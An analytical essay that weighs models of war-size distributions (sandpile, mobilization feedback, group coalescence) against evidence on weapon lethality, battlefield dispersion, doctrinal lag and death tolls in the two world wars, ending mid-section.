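Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, compares wars to slides on a sandpile. When sand trickles slowly onto a pile, the sides steepen until a grain sets off a slide. Most slides are small, a few carry away much of the pile, and their sizes follow a power law. Physicists call this self-organized criticality because the pile reaches its unstable state without anyone tuning it. In Cederman's model, states correspond to the pile and technological change to the falling sand.

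A manuscript of the paper posted online in 2010, Cederman's *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles*, gives the rules in full. About 200 states share a grid of 50 by 50 provinces. In each period:

1. Each state collects resources from its provinces, with less coming from distant ones.
2. It divides these resources among its borders, sending more to those with strong or hostile neighbors.
3. It may attack a neighbor. The chance that it goes ahead reaches one half when it has three times the neighbor's strength at that border.
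4. Fighting destroys 10 percent of the resources committed to a border in each period.
5. A winning attacker takes a province, which alters the balance of power for everyone nearby.

In this model, a state considers an unprovoked attack in only 1 period out of 100 when it and its neighbors are at peace, but in every period when it or a neighbor is at war. One conquest can therefore set off others. The size of a war is the total damage in a connected cluster of fighting.

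Technology determines how much a state can collect from a province at distance d, and how much force it can project there:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + (d/T)³)

(The manuscript's appendix has a minus sign before the 3, apparently a misprint, since distant provinces would then yield the most.) The most advanced technology raises T steadily from 2 to 22, so a province ten steps from the capital yields 11 percent of its resources at the start and 92 percent at the end. Each state catches up with the latest technology only about once in a run of 10,000 periods, so its power jumps while its neighbors' does not.

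In 15 runs of Cederman's model, war sizes typically spanned more than four orders of magnitude, and the median slope corresponds to a tail exponent α of 1.55. This is very close to Clauset's 1.53 for real wars, but the match is weak evidence for the model. Cederman fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, which is an unreliable way to estimate exponents, and α also depended on his rule for when one war ends and another begins. Lengthening the quiet spell that ends a war from 10 periods to 40 lowered α from 1.60 to 1.50.

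When Cederman removed technological change from the model, the power law disappeared and the largest wars were only about 25 times the size of the smallest. The power law also disappeared when nearby fighting no longer made states readier to attack. However, technological change is the only outside disturbance in the model, which has no alliances, secessions or civil wars. Without it, the borders settle into a balance that little can upset. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs some outside disturbance to produce a power law, but not that the disturbance has to be technological. Cederman also admits that he had to adjust the parameters considerably to get a power law, so the model doesn't fully meet the definition of self-organized criticality.

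Technology here means reach, such as better roads or railways, not killing power. The parameter closest to killing power is the 10 percent loss rate. If states behaved as before, doubling it would double the size of every war without changing the shape of the distribution. Losses also weaken states, but only slightly. A state that fought indefinitely on all its borders against equal opponents would settle about 9 percent below its peacetime strength, or 17 percent below at the doubled rate. The difference would matter mainly where a neighbor was already close to a three-to-one advantage. A moderately deadlier weapon should therefore barely change the shape of the tail, although none of the manuscript's experiments varied the loss rate.

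A weapon that makes attacking easier would have a larger effect. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001), which used an earlier version of the model, treated innovation as a drop in the advantage that a state needs before it attacks. When the required advantage fell by 5 percent, α was 1.75, compared with 1.41 when it fell by 15 percent. Between these two cases, the share of wars reaching a given size that grew to ten times that size rose from roughly 18 to 39 percent. Size here means how many pairs of states fought and for how long, not how many people died. The largest wars were also smaller than the power law predicts, and the limit on their size was higher when the simulated world was larger.

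*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* reports that Europe's wars were bloodier on average when defenders had the advantage, which is evidence against this version.

### Armies that drive each other's growth

Cederman, Warren and Sornette proposed a model with no technology at all, to explain the break that they found at 1789. Two states are raising armies. S₁ and S₂ are their numbers of soldiers, N₁ and N₂ their populations, and g and h are constants:

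dS₁/dt = g × (S₁/N₁)^b × (S₂/N₂)^c

dS₂/dt = h × (S₂/N₂)^b × (S₁/N₁)^c

The exponent b describes how a state's existing army helps it to recruit more soldiers, and c describes how the enemy's army does. People are easier to persuade to fight when the other side is visibly arming. If the two armies start in the right proportion, they keep it, and both equations reduce to

dS/dt = K × S^(b+c)

If b + c = 1, the armies grow exponentially. If b + c > 1, they grow faster than that, and in the equation they reach infinite size at a finite date. This can happen even when b and c are each below 1. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.65, doubling only a state's own army multiplies its recruitment by 1.6, but doubling both armies multiplies it by 2.5.

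Cederman and colleagues link army size to deaths by assuming that war breaks out at a random moment during the build-up and that deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers then under arms. The probability that war breaks out when the armies are near size S is proportional to the time they spend near that size, which is inversely proportional to their speed of growth. The density of war sizes is therefore proportional to S^(−(b+c)), so α = b + c.

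Under this model, the break at 1789 means that b + c fell from 1.65 to 1.35. Cederman and colleagues describe this as a dramatic strengthening of the feedback, which is true only in the sense that the lower exponents make recruitment faster. It is about four times faster when both states have 1 percent of their people under arms, if g and h stay the same. But as mobilization rises from 1 to 10 percent, recruitment speeds up only 22-fold under the later exponents, compared with 45-fold under the earlier ones. The tail gets heavier because armies spend relatively more of the build-up at large sizes, not because each recruit does more to bring in the next.

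The fitted exponent also can't show whether the feedback changed. In an extension of the model, war becomes more likely as mobilization nears its peak, with a parameter γ between 0 and 1 for the strength of this tendency. Then

α = 1 + (1 − γ)(b + c − 1)

If b + c stayed at 1.65 and γ rose from 0 to 0.46, α would still fall to 1.35. That would mean recruitment worked as before but states started wars later in the build-up.

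A deadlier weapon raises deaths per soldier, which changes only the scale of the distribution unless the increase is proportionally greater for large armies. Oka and colleagues found that deaths in a conflict grow as the number of fighters to the power 1.18, and applying this to the later period would lower α from 1.35 to about 1.30. The equations don't limit army size, so an army can outgrow its population.

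The direct evidence for the feedback is weak. Cederman and colleagues found that the share of the population under arms followed a power law across states in 1917 and 1945, but not in 1910 or 1938. Almost any theory would predict unusual mobilization at the height of a world war, and yearly data are too coarse to show which states' recruiting prompted others to recruit. The model's use of army size at the outbreak of war is also doubtful, because France had already been at war for a year when it began its mass call-up in 1793.

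### Fighting groups that merge and break up

A third model concerns insurgencies and the sizes of individual attacks within a war. Juan Camilo Bohorquez, Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and others published it in 2009. Johnson Restrepo, Spagat and colleagues, in *A Computational Science Approach to Understanding Human Conflict*, work through a simplified version in which fighters belong to groups that keep changing:

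1. Pick a group at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked.
2. With a small probability ν_frag, it breaks up into single fighters.
3. Otherwise, pick a second group in the same way. With probability ν_coal, the two merge.

After many rounds, the number of groups of size s settles down to approximately

n(s) ∝ s^(−2.5) × e^(−s/s₀)

The first factor is a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and the second cuts it off at sizes well above s₀. For small ν_frag, s₀ is close to ((ν_frag + 2ν_coal)/ν_frag)². It is about 40,000 fighters if groups break up 1 percent of the time and otherwise merge, and about 360 if they break up 10 percent of the time. Johnson Restrepo and colleagues conclude that an army can prevent the deadliest groups from forming by regularly breaking up small ones.

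To get from groups to deaths, the model assumes that an attack kills in proportion to the group's size and that groups of all sizes attack equally often. If larger groups attacked more often in proportion to their size, so that a group of 100 attacked ten times as often as a group of 10, the distribution of attack sizes would have an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2.5.

Exponents for real conflicts do cluster around 2.5, both in Uppsala's data on armed conflicts and in 16,399 attacks by 60 terrorist organizations from 1998 to 2016. These groups had very different weapons, which is some evidence that weapons don't set the shape of the distribution. But the exponents vary a good deal, and the model is hard to refute because it can produce anything from about 1.5 to 3.5 if a group's chance of merging or breaking up depends on its size.

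Some of the data are also poor. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, note that 36 percent of the Angolan "events" in Uppsala's data combine several incidents. Removing these raised the p-value for the power law from 0.14 to 0.81, which indicates a much better fit. Another project records 10 deaths whenever the number is unknown, which produces a large artificial spike at 10 in the figures for Yemen.

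A power-law exponent of 2.5 for the sizes of events within wars seems to conflict with one of around 1.5 for total deaths across wars. To reconcile them, Spagat and colleagues simulated 1,000 wars. Each war had its own exponent, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its own number of events, drawn from a lognormal distribution. They added up the deaths in each war and fitted a power law to samples of 100 totals. The fitted exponent was mostly between 1.5 and 1.7. They attribute the heavier tail to a few wars that combine many events with an unusually high share of large ones.

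If the smallest event kills one person, a war with 1,000 events and an exponent of 2.5 would kill about 3,000 people on average. With an exponent of 1.5, the largest event alone would typically kill about a million. About 1 in 44 simulated wars has an exponent of 1.5 or lower, so much of the heavy tail comes from the assumed spread of exponents. The number of events is also an assumption, and the simulation drew deaths from power laws without simulating groups merging or breaking up. The simulation shows that the two exponents are compatible, but any other theory that produced 2.5 within wars would pass the same test. Johnson Restrepo and colleagues say they have tried and failed to derive the lower exponent mathematically.

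If a weapon doubled the deaths that each fighter could cause, every attack would be twice as large and the upper limit on a single attack would double, but the exponent would stay at 2.5. In the full model, which includes the opposing army, a larger gap in strength between the sides makes the slope steeper. A weapon that only one side has could therefore change the shape of the distribution by making large attacks relatively rarer.

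### Many mechanisms, one curve

These three models share little except the kind of curve they produce. Cederman acknowledges that a power law doesn't prove self-organized criticality, and points out that models of forest fires give slopes similar to those for wars. An even simpler process, with no borders, recruits or groups, also produces Clauset's exponent. If every war's death toll doubles each year and 31 percent of ongoing wars end each year, about 69 percent survive each doubling. About 30 percent of wars that reach any given size then go on to reach ten times that size, which corresponds to α = 1.53. The exponent is the same if tolls double and 31 percent of wars end every month instead of every year.

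A good fit to the sizes of wars is therefore almost no evidence for one of these mechanisms over another. It also can't show how a faster way of killing would affect those sizes. If a weapon made tolls quadruple each year and wars ended at the same rate as before, α would fall to about 1.26. If the extra deaths also made wars end twice as fast, α would be 1.53, the same as without the weapon.

Clauset and colleagues studied civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 to see whether large wars start out intense, last a long time, or escalate. They found that wars became large mainly by escalating. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while interstate wars kept a constant risk of escalating further. This is evidence against any theory in which a war's size depends mainly on the armies present at the start. But the data begin after Hiroshima, so they can't show whether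 escalation worked differently before nuclear weapons.

### Evidence that would separate structure from technology

The total for any war can be split into three parts:

deaths = states involved × soldiers per state × deaths per soldier

If Cederman's sandpile model is right, the largest wars should stand out mainly in the number of states they draw in. If mobilization feedback is right, they should stand out in the number of soldiers per state. If weapons are the main cause, deaths per soldier should rise when a new weapon arrives, in small wars as well as large ones, and most in armies that face the weapon before adapting to it. Comparing armies with the same weapons but different recruitment systems would provide a further test, because only the structural explanations predict that their wars would differ in size.

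The split is imperfect because weapons can also affect the other two parts. If Parker is right that cannon led to new fortresses and the fortresses to larger armies, gunpowder raised the number of soldiers per state, but a simple comparison would count that increase as an effect of recruitment. Comparing dates and places could help separate the two effects, by showing whether armies grew first where the new weapons and fortresses appeared. Deaths per soldier are easier to study, because many battle records give both the number of troops engaged and the number lost.

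## Battlefield losses, dispersion and the delay in adapting to new weapons

Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the weapons of a large army became, in theory, more than 200 times as lethal, yet a soldier's risk of death or injury on a day of battle fell. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel who became a military historian, thought the risk fell mainly because armies spread out. Battle records support part of his explanation, although his measure of lethality has serious flaws.

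### Dupuy's lethality index

Dupuy presented his index in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. For most weapons, it is a simple product:

lethality = strikes per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 + √(range in yards / 1,000), so it is about 1 for a sword and 1.775 for a rifle with a range of 600 yards. For the rifled musket of the 1850s, Dupuy assumed 150 shots an hour, one target per shot and an 80 percent chance that a hit would disable. With an accuracy of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9, the product is 150 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 153 (his list has 154). For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of their weapons, multiplied the sum by the square root of the vehicle's speed, and added points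 for its ability to survive hits.

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Seventeenth-century musket | 19 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Rifled musket, 1850s | 154 |
| Magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| Eighteenth-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| Machine gun, First World War | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| 105 mm howitzer, Second World War | 644,000 |
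| Medium tank, Second World War | 2.2 million |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48.6 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661.5 million |

By this measure, a seventeenth-century musket was less lethal than a longbow, and most of the growth came after 1850.

To compare weapons from different periods, Dupuy assumed that every target occupies 4 square feet, like a soldier in a tightly packed formation. A shell from the French 75 gun covers 2,700 square feet when it bursts, so he counted 675 targets per shot. But in a typical Second World War corps there were about 480,000 square feet per soldier on average, so shells landing at random would catch about one soldier per 180 shots.

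The assumption of a dense crowd affects the scores of nuclear weapons most. Dupuy gave a one-megaton bomb a blast area of 95 square miles, and his score implies that 660 million people are standing in it, more than three times the population of the United States at the time. A Second World War corps would have had about 5,500 soldiers in an area that size. The index therefore measures what a weapon could do to a dense crowd, but armies spread out as weapons improved.

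### Comparing lethality with dispersion

Dupuy added up the scores of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men and compared the total with the area the force occupied. He later revised the area estimates and extended them back to antiquity and forward to the Arab–Israeli war of 1973.

| Era | Lethality index of 100,000 men | Area in 1964 study (km²) | Area in later work (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
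| Antiquity | Not given | Not given | 1 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 million | 21 | 20 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 million | 27 | 26 |
| First World War | 232.8 million | 363 | 248 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 million | 4,473 | 2,750 |
| Arab–Israeli war of 1973 | Not given | Not given | 4,000 |

If losses rise in proportion to lethality and fall in proportion to the area per soldier, then

expected change in daily losses = growth in lethality / growth in area per soldier

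From the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, lethality grew 233-fold and the area per soldier, using the 1964 figures, grew 215-fold. Daily losses should therefore have risen by about 8 percent.

The loss rates in the 1964 study seem to agree, but Dupuy warned that its Napoleonic and Normandy figures were far from certain to be comparable. The winning side in a Napoleonic battle lost an average of 15 percent of its men killed or wounded, and the losing side lost 20 percent. Units of the US First Army in Normandy in July 1944 lost about 18 percent a day. The Napoleonic figures cover whole armies, while the Normandy figure covers only the most heavily engaged units for very brief periods.

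Casualty rates depend heavily on the size of the unit. According to the Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, a company of 200 soldiers in intensive combat can have a casualty rate up to 70 times that of an army group, though its soldiers are only about seven times as exposed to fire. Dupuy later put the average casualty rate for a Second World War division in battle at 1 to 3 percent a day. If a typical Napoleonic battle lasted one day and each army suffered about 17.5 percent casualties, daily losses fell by a factor of 6 to 18 instead of rising by 8 percent. A division is also much smaller than a Napoleonic army, so comparing equal-sized forces would probably show an even larger fall.

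*The Effects of Dispersion on Combat* (Lawrence, 1996) found a similar decline in a database of 605 engagements. The percentage of soldiers lost per day was roughly level from the 1600s until the Napoleonic Wars, then fell steadily through the Arab–Israeli wars. Some of this fall may come from how historians define battles. Before 1900, most battles lasted one to three days and had clear boundaries. Later armies fought along continuous fronts for months, so analysts have to choose when a battle starts and ends, and including quiet days lowers the daily loss rate.

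### Problems with the index and the areas

There is good evidence for two explanations of the gap between the 8 percent rise and the actual fall. The index may exaggerate the growth in lethality, and armies may have found ways to protect soldiers besides spreading out.

The index depends heavily on how it scores vehicles. In Dupuy's Second World War corps, 265 tanks account for about 45 percent of the total score and 50 fighter-bombers for another 12 percent, though he attributed only 3 percent of casualties in that war to aerial bombs. If the index counted only rifles, machine guns and artillery, lethality would have grown about 86-fold since Napoleon. Dividing that by the same growth in area would predict a 60 percent fall in daily losses, closer to the recorded fall but still smaller than it.

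The artillery scores don't match battlefield results either. The French 75 scores 86 times as high as the Napoleonic 12-pounder. Yet by Dupuy's own estimates, a 12-pounder inflicted about 24 casualties in a Napoleonic battle, and a French 75 about 28 on a day of intensive combat in 1918. Dispersion explains much of the mismatch between scores and casualties, so the index can't predict casualties without a separate and accurate measure of how exposed soldiers were.

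Dupuy's areas are a poor measure of exposure. Between the two world wars, the area in his 1964 figures grew twelvefold, while Lawrence found that the number of soldiers per kilometer of front fell by a factor of only a little over 1.5. Much of the increase in area comes from depth, which grew from 13 to 45 miles. Soldiers far behind the front were safer than front-line infantry, but including them in the average doesn't show how widely the infantry had spread.

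Lawrence also looked for a statistical relationship between dispersion and casualties but found none, and the researchers he asked who had worked with the same data had not seen one either. A colleague who used Dupuy's combat model for First World War battles multiplied the model's losses by four, a number he had chosen from experience. Other scoring methods cannot easily fix the model. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018) cautions that combining scores from one such method with casualty curves from historical battles should not be expected to give valid estimates.

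These problems make the index a weak measure of how much deadlier any particular weapon made war. The finding that daily losses fell is more reliable and doesn't depend on the index.

### Why total losses could still rise

The total losses in a battle depend on more than the daily rate:

total losses = soldiers engaged × share lost per day × days of fighting

At Borodino in 1812, the French and Russian armies lost around 70,000 men in one day. In the Battle of the Somme in 1916, the two sides lost more than a million men over 141 days, or about 7,000 a day. That was a tenth of Borodino's daily toll, but the total was about 14 times as high. Conscription and railways made the higher total possible by letting commanders keep replacing the men they had lost.

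A deadlier weapon can also make battles longer. Dupuy argued that rifled muskets forced the armies of the American Civil War to fight from farther apart, which kept down the rate of loss but made quick, decisive victories less common. The trenches of 1914 protected soldiers from machine guns and shells but made it very hard for either side to win. Weapons could therefore lower a soldier's daily risk while increasing the war's total military deaths.

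Splitting war deaths into three parts, as in the discussion of models, hides this effect. Deaths per soldier over a whole war depend on both the daily risk of death and the number of days of fighting, and a new weapon can raise one while lowering the other.

### Biddle's account of modern tactics

Lawrence concluded that dispersion was only one of several ways armies reduced losses. Soldiers also fought at longer range and made more use of cover and concealment. He found that armies in the American Civil War packed about as many men into each kilometer of front as Napoleonic armies, yet lost a smaller percentage of their men per day, so dispersion along the front can't explain the lower loss rate.

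In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that by about 1900 firepower had become so lethal that large groups of soldiers could no longer cross open ground in view of the enemy. By 1918, the major European armies had found a solution, which he calls the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from one piece of cover to the next while artillery and machine guns force the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, artillery and later tanks work together to make up for one another's weaknesses. Defenders spread out in depth, hide their positions and hold back reserves for counterattacks.

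Dupuy's figures present dispersion as a feature of an era, but Biddle argues that it is part of a difficult skill, which armies of the same era master to very different degrees. Better weapons do far more harm to armies that lack this skill, so new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies instead of making every war deadlier.

Biddle tested this with three offensives whose results are hard to explain by equipment alone. In March 1918, the Germans broke through the British lines with hardly any tanks. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but lost several hundred tanks against a deep defense and failed to break through. In 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Biddle attributes the 1991 result to the combination of advanced weapons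 and Iraqi mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions.

Three cases can't establish how often skill matters more than equipment. Skill is hard to measure separately from success, because an analyst who knows that an army suffered heavy losses can nearly always find errors in its tactics. The theory also explains the outcome of battles better than the size of wars. Two armies that have mastered the modern system may protect their soldiers well on any given day, and for that reason fight each other for years.

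### How long adaptation takes

Doctrinal lag is the time armies take to develop tactics that exploit a new weapon or protect against it. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization divided a weapon's development into invention, adoption and assimilation, meaning full integration into an army's tactics and organization. Its survey of weapons since antiquity found that modern armies usually took 15 to 20 years to adopt an invention and about 20 more to assimilate it. The time needed for assimilation had hardly changed in a century, even though inventions were arriving faster.

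Armies were slow to adapt to new weapons partly because they rarely got to test their methods. A French officer commissioned at 21 in 1872 would have been 63 when he first faced a European enemy in 1914. Stocks of old weapons and tight peacetime budgets also discouraged change, as did senior officers who had built their careers on the methods of the previous war.

The 20-year figure is less precise than it sounds. One of the study's signs that a weapon has been assimilated is a sharp fall in the losses of the army using it. Because falling losses help define the end of the lag, we can't also use the lag to explain them. It is better to date each stage separately.

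| Weapon | Invention | Mass use in war | Peak losses | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifled musket | Minié bullet, 1849 | Crimea, 1854–1856; United States, 1861–1865 | 1863–1864 in the United States | Routine trenches by 1864; looser formations after 1870 |
| Machine gun and quick-firing artillery | Maxim gun, 1884; French 75, 1897 | 1904–1905; Europe from 1914 | August–September 1914 for France | Trenches, late 1914; new methods of attack, 1917–1918 |
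| Small attack drones | Armed hobby drones in Iraq, about 2016 | Ukraine from 2023 | Not yet known | Under way, with no settled solution |

### The rifled musket

The traditional view is that generals in the American Civil War caused needless slaughter by using tactics designed for the smoothbore musket against troops armed with rifled muskets. A smoothbore was accurate to about 100 yards, while a rifled musket could kill at several hundred. Grady McWhiney and Perry Jamieson made this case in *Attack and Die* (1982), a study of Confederate tactics.

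Later historians, including Paddy Griffith and Earl Hess, collected reports of the distances at which infantry opened fire. The average was a little over 100 yards, not much farther than in Napoleon's time. Woods and smoke often blocked the view, and most soldiers had little target practice. The bullet also flew in a high arc, so a shot aimed at someone 300 yards away would pass over the heads of soldiers halfway there. Hess argues that the armies dug trenches in 1864 mainly because they now stayed in contact for weeks, rather than because of the rifle.

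Casualty figures fit this revised view better. In the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's data, Civil War armies lost about 14 percent killed and wounded per battle, compared with 15 to 20 percent for Napoleonic armies. Reports of firing distances suggest that Civil War armies usually didn't fight at long range, which weakens Dupuy's explanation, consistent with the traditional view, that the rifle's long range kept the armies apart and so held losses down.

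Dupuy calculated that, in an average battle, a Civil War rifle caused 1.84 times as many casualties as a Napoleonic musket. However, a table in the same study shows the rifle causing slightly fewer, 0.131 per battle compared with 0.139 for the musket. The higher figure also follows almost entirely from his assumptions, so it is almost no evidence about the rifle itself. He assumed that small arms caused 35 percent of casualties in Napoleonic battles, on what he called "rather scanty evidence", and 86 percent in the Civil War. Even if two of his typical armies of 100,000 inflicted the same total casualties, these percentages and the number of muskets and rifles in each army would make the rifle 1.9 times as lethal.

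The rifled musket is therefore a doubtful example of armies adapting their doctrine too slowly, because its effect was small and gave them little to adapt to.

### Machine guns and quick-firing artillery

The evidence that slow adaptation increased losses is much stronger for 1914. European armies had used machine guns in colonial wars for decades. Both sides had machine guns and modern artillery in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, and European officers observed the fighting. Many concluded that determined infantry could still take defended positions, because the Japanese had done so, with heavy losses, and won the war.

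French doctrine had moved in the same direction. Ardant du Picq, an officer who died in 1870, had studied fear in battle and the difficulty of getting dispersed soldiers to advance. In an essay for the 1964 study, the historian Theodore Ropp explains that the next generation turned du Picq's work into the dangerous idea that morale and training alone could overcome the new weapons. On August 22, 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died, by the usual count, most of them in attacks across open country. It was the deadliest day in French military history, 30 years after the Maxim gun was invented and 17 years after the French 75 was.

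Armies learned to defend against these weapons much faster than they learned to attack with them. Trenches stretched from Switzerland to the sea within about three months, but the Germans did not develop small combat teams that used machine guns and mortars to cover their own advance until 1917 and 1918. Ropp found it "quite astonishing" how quickly small units countered the new weapons, compared with how slowly armies developed offensive uses for them. The delay in learning to attack helps explain the stalemate.

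Losses remained high in 1918 despite the new tactics. Germany lost well over half a million men in its offensives between March and July, because armies on the move no longer had the shelter of their trenches. By the study's standard of a sharp fall in losses, the Germans had not yet assimilated the machine gun, although they had learned how to gain ground with it.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine used small drones for observation from the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2023, they began using large numbers of first-person-view drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using live video. Ukraine's government reported making more than a million drones in 2024.

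In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. That figure covers equipment, not people. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

The best-known casualty figures come from the warring parties. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the defense committee in Ukraine's parliament, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that drones accounted for more than 80 percent of Russian targets destroyed, which is not a share of casualties.

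These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Drones film their own attacks, while the damage from a mine or shell may go unseen. Ukraine also rewards units for confirmed drone strikes, which gives them a reason to record as many as possible. It is also hard to decide which weapon to credit when a drone destroys a vehicle that a mine has already disabled, or finds a target for artillery. Still, even if the true share of casualties were only half, small drones would be one of the main causes of death in the war.

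A high share of casualties from drones doesn't show that drones raised the total. Ukraine turned to them partly because it was short of artillery shells, so some of the drones' victims would otherwise have died from shellfire. By Ukraine's count, Russian losses averaged more than 1,500 killed and wounded a day in November 2024, the first month above that level. But Russia was attacking along much of the front at the time, so it is hard to separate the effect of drones from that of Russia's tactics.

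Dupuy's index would not have predicted the importance of drones. Suppose a team launches four an hour at targets 11,000 yards away, half of them hit, and each explosion covers 1,000 square feet. Even with perfect reliability, the score is only about 2,200, less than one 290th of a Second World War howitzer's. The index has no factor for finding a target, which drones do exceptionally well. Reynolds and Watling, in *Measuring Lethality*, caution against expressing lethality as a single number because it can hide such dependencies. Their measure of a force's potential includes how quickly it acquires targets.

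Adaptation has been quick but incomplete. Both armies jam the drones' radio signals, hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles. In 2024, Russia began using drones connected to their pilots by optical fiber, which jamming can't affect. Infantry now often advance in groups of two or three, which continues the long trend toward dispersion. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in August 2023, Biddle argued that new weapons had not revolutionized the war and that its loss rates had precedents in the world wars. Drone numbers have grown since then, so his conclusion about loss rates needs testing against data from 2024 onward.

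### What lag means for statistical tests

Statistical tests for a break at the date of an invention will often place the break too early. The Maxim gun, for example, dates from 1884. At Clauset's pre-1940 rate of one large interstate war every 6.2 years, we would expect about five large wars from 1884 to 1913 and four from 1914 to 1939. If the machine gun had tripled the number of large wars, but only from 1914, there would be 12 in the later period and 17 overall, instead of the expected 9. A test that started in 1884 would therefore show less than a doubling, and with so few wars it could easily fail to detect even that.

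Searching for the date of a change, as Fagan and colleagues did, avoids this problem but creates another. If we allow any lag between 10 and 35 years, the weapons introduced from the Minié bullet in 1849 to the hydrogen bomb in 1952 could account for a change in almost any year from 1859 to 1987. A match between a change and a weapon is then very weak evidence that the weapon caused it. It would be fairer to choose the date in advance, such as the start of the first war in which both sides had the weapon in large numbers.

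A test for a single lasting change could miss a weapon's effect even if it used the right date. Losses may rise when the weapon comes into mass use and fall again when armies adapt, and averaging over the whole period would hide both movements. The two changes that Fagan and colleagues found, around 1910 and 1950, look like a rise and a fall, but the timing doesn't fit adaptation to the machine gun. The major armies had developed the necessary tactics by 1918, and the largest war on record began 21 years later. The delay in adapting tactics can help explain why the first battles of 1914 were so deadly, but not why the Second World War was so large.

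## What killed people in the two world wars

The First World War killed between 15 and 20 million people, and the Second probably 60 to 70 million. Soldiers made up about half or more of the dead in the first war, but most of the dead in the second were civilians. New weapons explain a good deal about how the soldiers died, but much less about how the civilians did.

### How many died

The military toll of the First World War is the best-documented figure. *War Losses* (Prost 2014) compares four estimates, which range from 9.2 million to 10.1 million. Much of the gap comes from armies with poor records. Disease killed about 467,000 of the 772,000 Ottoman soldiers who died, so leaving out disease cuts the Ottoman toll by more than half.

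No government office recorded which civilian deaths were due to the war. *Military and Civilian Losses of the States* (Hirschfeld, Krumeich and Renz, 2012) lists 5.95 million, with no figure for Russia, and other estimates reach 9.7 million. Prost considers all such totals guesswork. For example, he finds one source's figure of 600,000 for France hard to believe, even with the influenza epidemic of 1918–1919 included. He calculates that the epidemic caused at most 175,000 extra deaths in the unoccupied part of the country.

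Estimates for the Second World War vary much more. Lane's *History Ireland* review of Cormac Ó Gráda's *The Hidden Victims* (2024) gives the conservative estimates as 15 million combatants and 25.5 million civilians. Gerlach (2024), in *Famines and Imperialism*, puts the total at about 70 million, including about 30 million in the military. The lower military figure can't include all deaths in service. Germany lost about 5.3 million soldiers and the Soviet Union 8.7 million by its official count, which would leave 1 million for all other countries combined, and Japan alone lost about 2 million. Estimates of the total differ mainly because historians disagree about Soviet losses (20 to 27 million) and Chinese losses (14 to 35 million).

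Ó Gráda argues that the two wars together killed about 65 million civilians, rather than the usual estimate of 35 million. His total depends partly on the end date he uses for each war, and he counts famine deaths up to 1947. According to The Irish Times (2024), famine was the largest cause of death in the two wars only if the count includes Soviet deaths from 1918 to 1922.

### Deaths by cause

Army doctors knew more about what wounded their patients than about what killed the men who never reached them. In the French army, shells caused 60 percent of wounds in the First World War and bullets 34 percent. These figures may overstate artillery's share of deaths, because bullet wounds were more often fatal. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons*, by Bellamy and Zajtchuk, reproduces German data from the Eastern Front in the Second World War, where bullets killed 30 percent of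 the soldiers they hit, artillery shells 19 percent and mortar shells 8 percent. If the rates for bullets and artillery shells also applied to the French wounded, bullets would have killed about as many of them as shells.

In a sample of 14,486 German dead from the First World War, fragments from shells, grenades and mortar bombs killed 56 percent and bullets killed 39 percent. But the sample covers less than 1 percent of Germany's military dead. A reasonable range for explosive weapons' share of deaths in that war is 50 to 60 percent. The share varied with the enemy and the terrain. Bullets caused 14 percent of American wounds in 1918, but 62 percent of American deaths on the jungle island of Bougainville in 1944.

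No worldwide breakdown exists for either war. The first two rows of the table are rough estimates based on an assumed 8 million soldiers killed in combat in the First World War and 15 million in the Second.

| Cause | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Shells, mortar bombs and grenades | 4–5 million | 7–8 million |
| Bullets | 3–4 million | 5–7 million |
| Bombing of cities | Few | At least 1 million in Germany and Japan |
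| Hunger and related disease | 9–15 million, counting Soviet deaths to 1922 | 20–21 million, counting deaths to 1947 |
| Genocide | Up to 2 million | 5.5–6 million Jews, as well as Roma and others |
| Deaths of prisoners of war | About 180,000 Russians, as well as others | About 3 million Soviets, as well as others |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Most of the Soviet prisoners died of hunger, cold and disease. Many Armenians died of hunger and thirst after Ottoman forces drove them into the desert, and many Jews starved in ghettos. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) estimates that 1.4 million Japanese soldiers also starved.

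The World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945*, citing Ó Gráda, claims that hunger killed as many people as direct violence in each war. For the Second World War, this fits only the lowest estimates of total deaths. If the war killed 60 to 70 million people, hunger killed about a third of them, which is still more than twice as many as shells, mortar bombs and grenades killed.

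### Germany's military deaths in three wars

Military deaths are the product of four factors:

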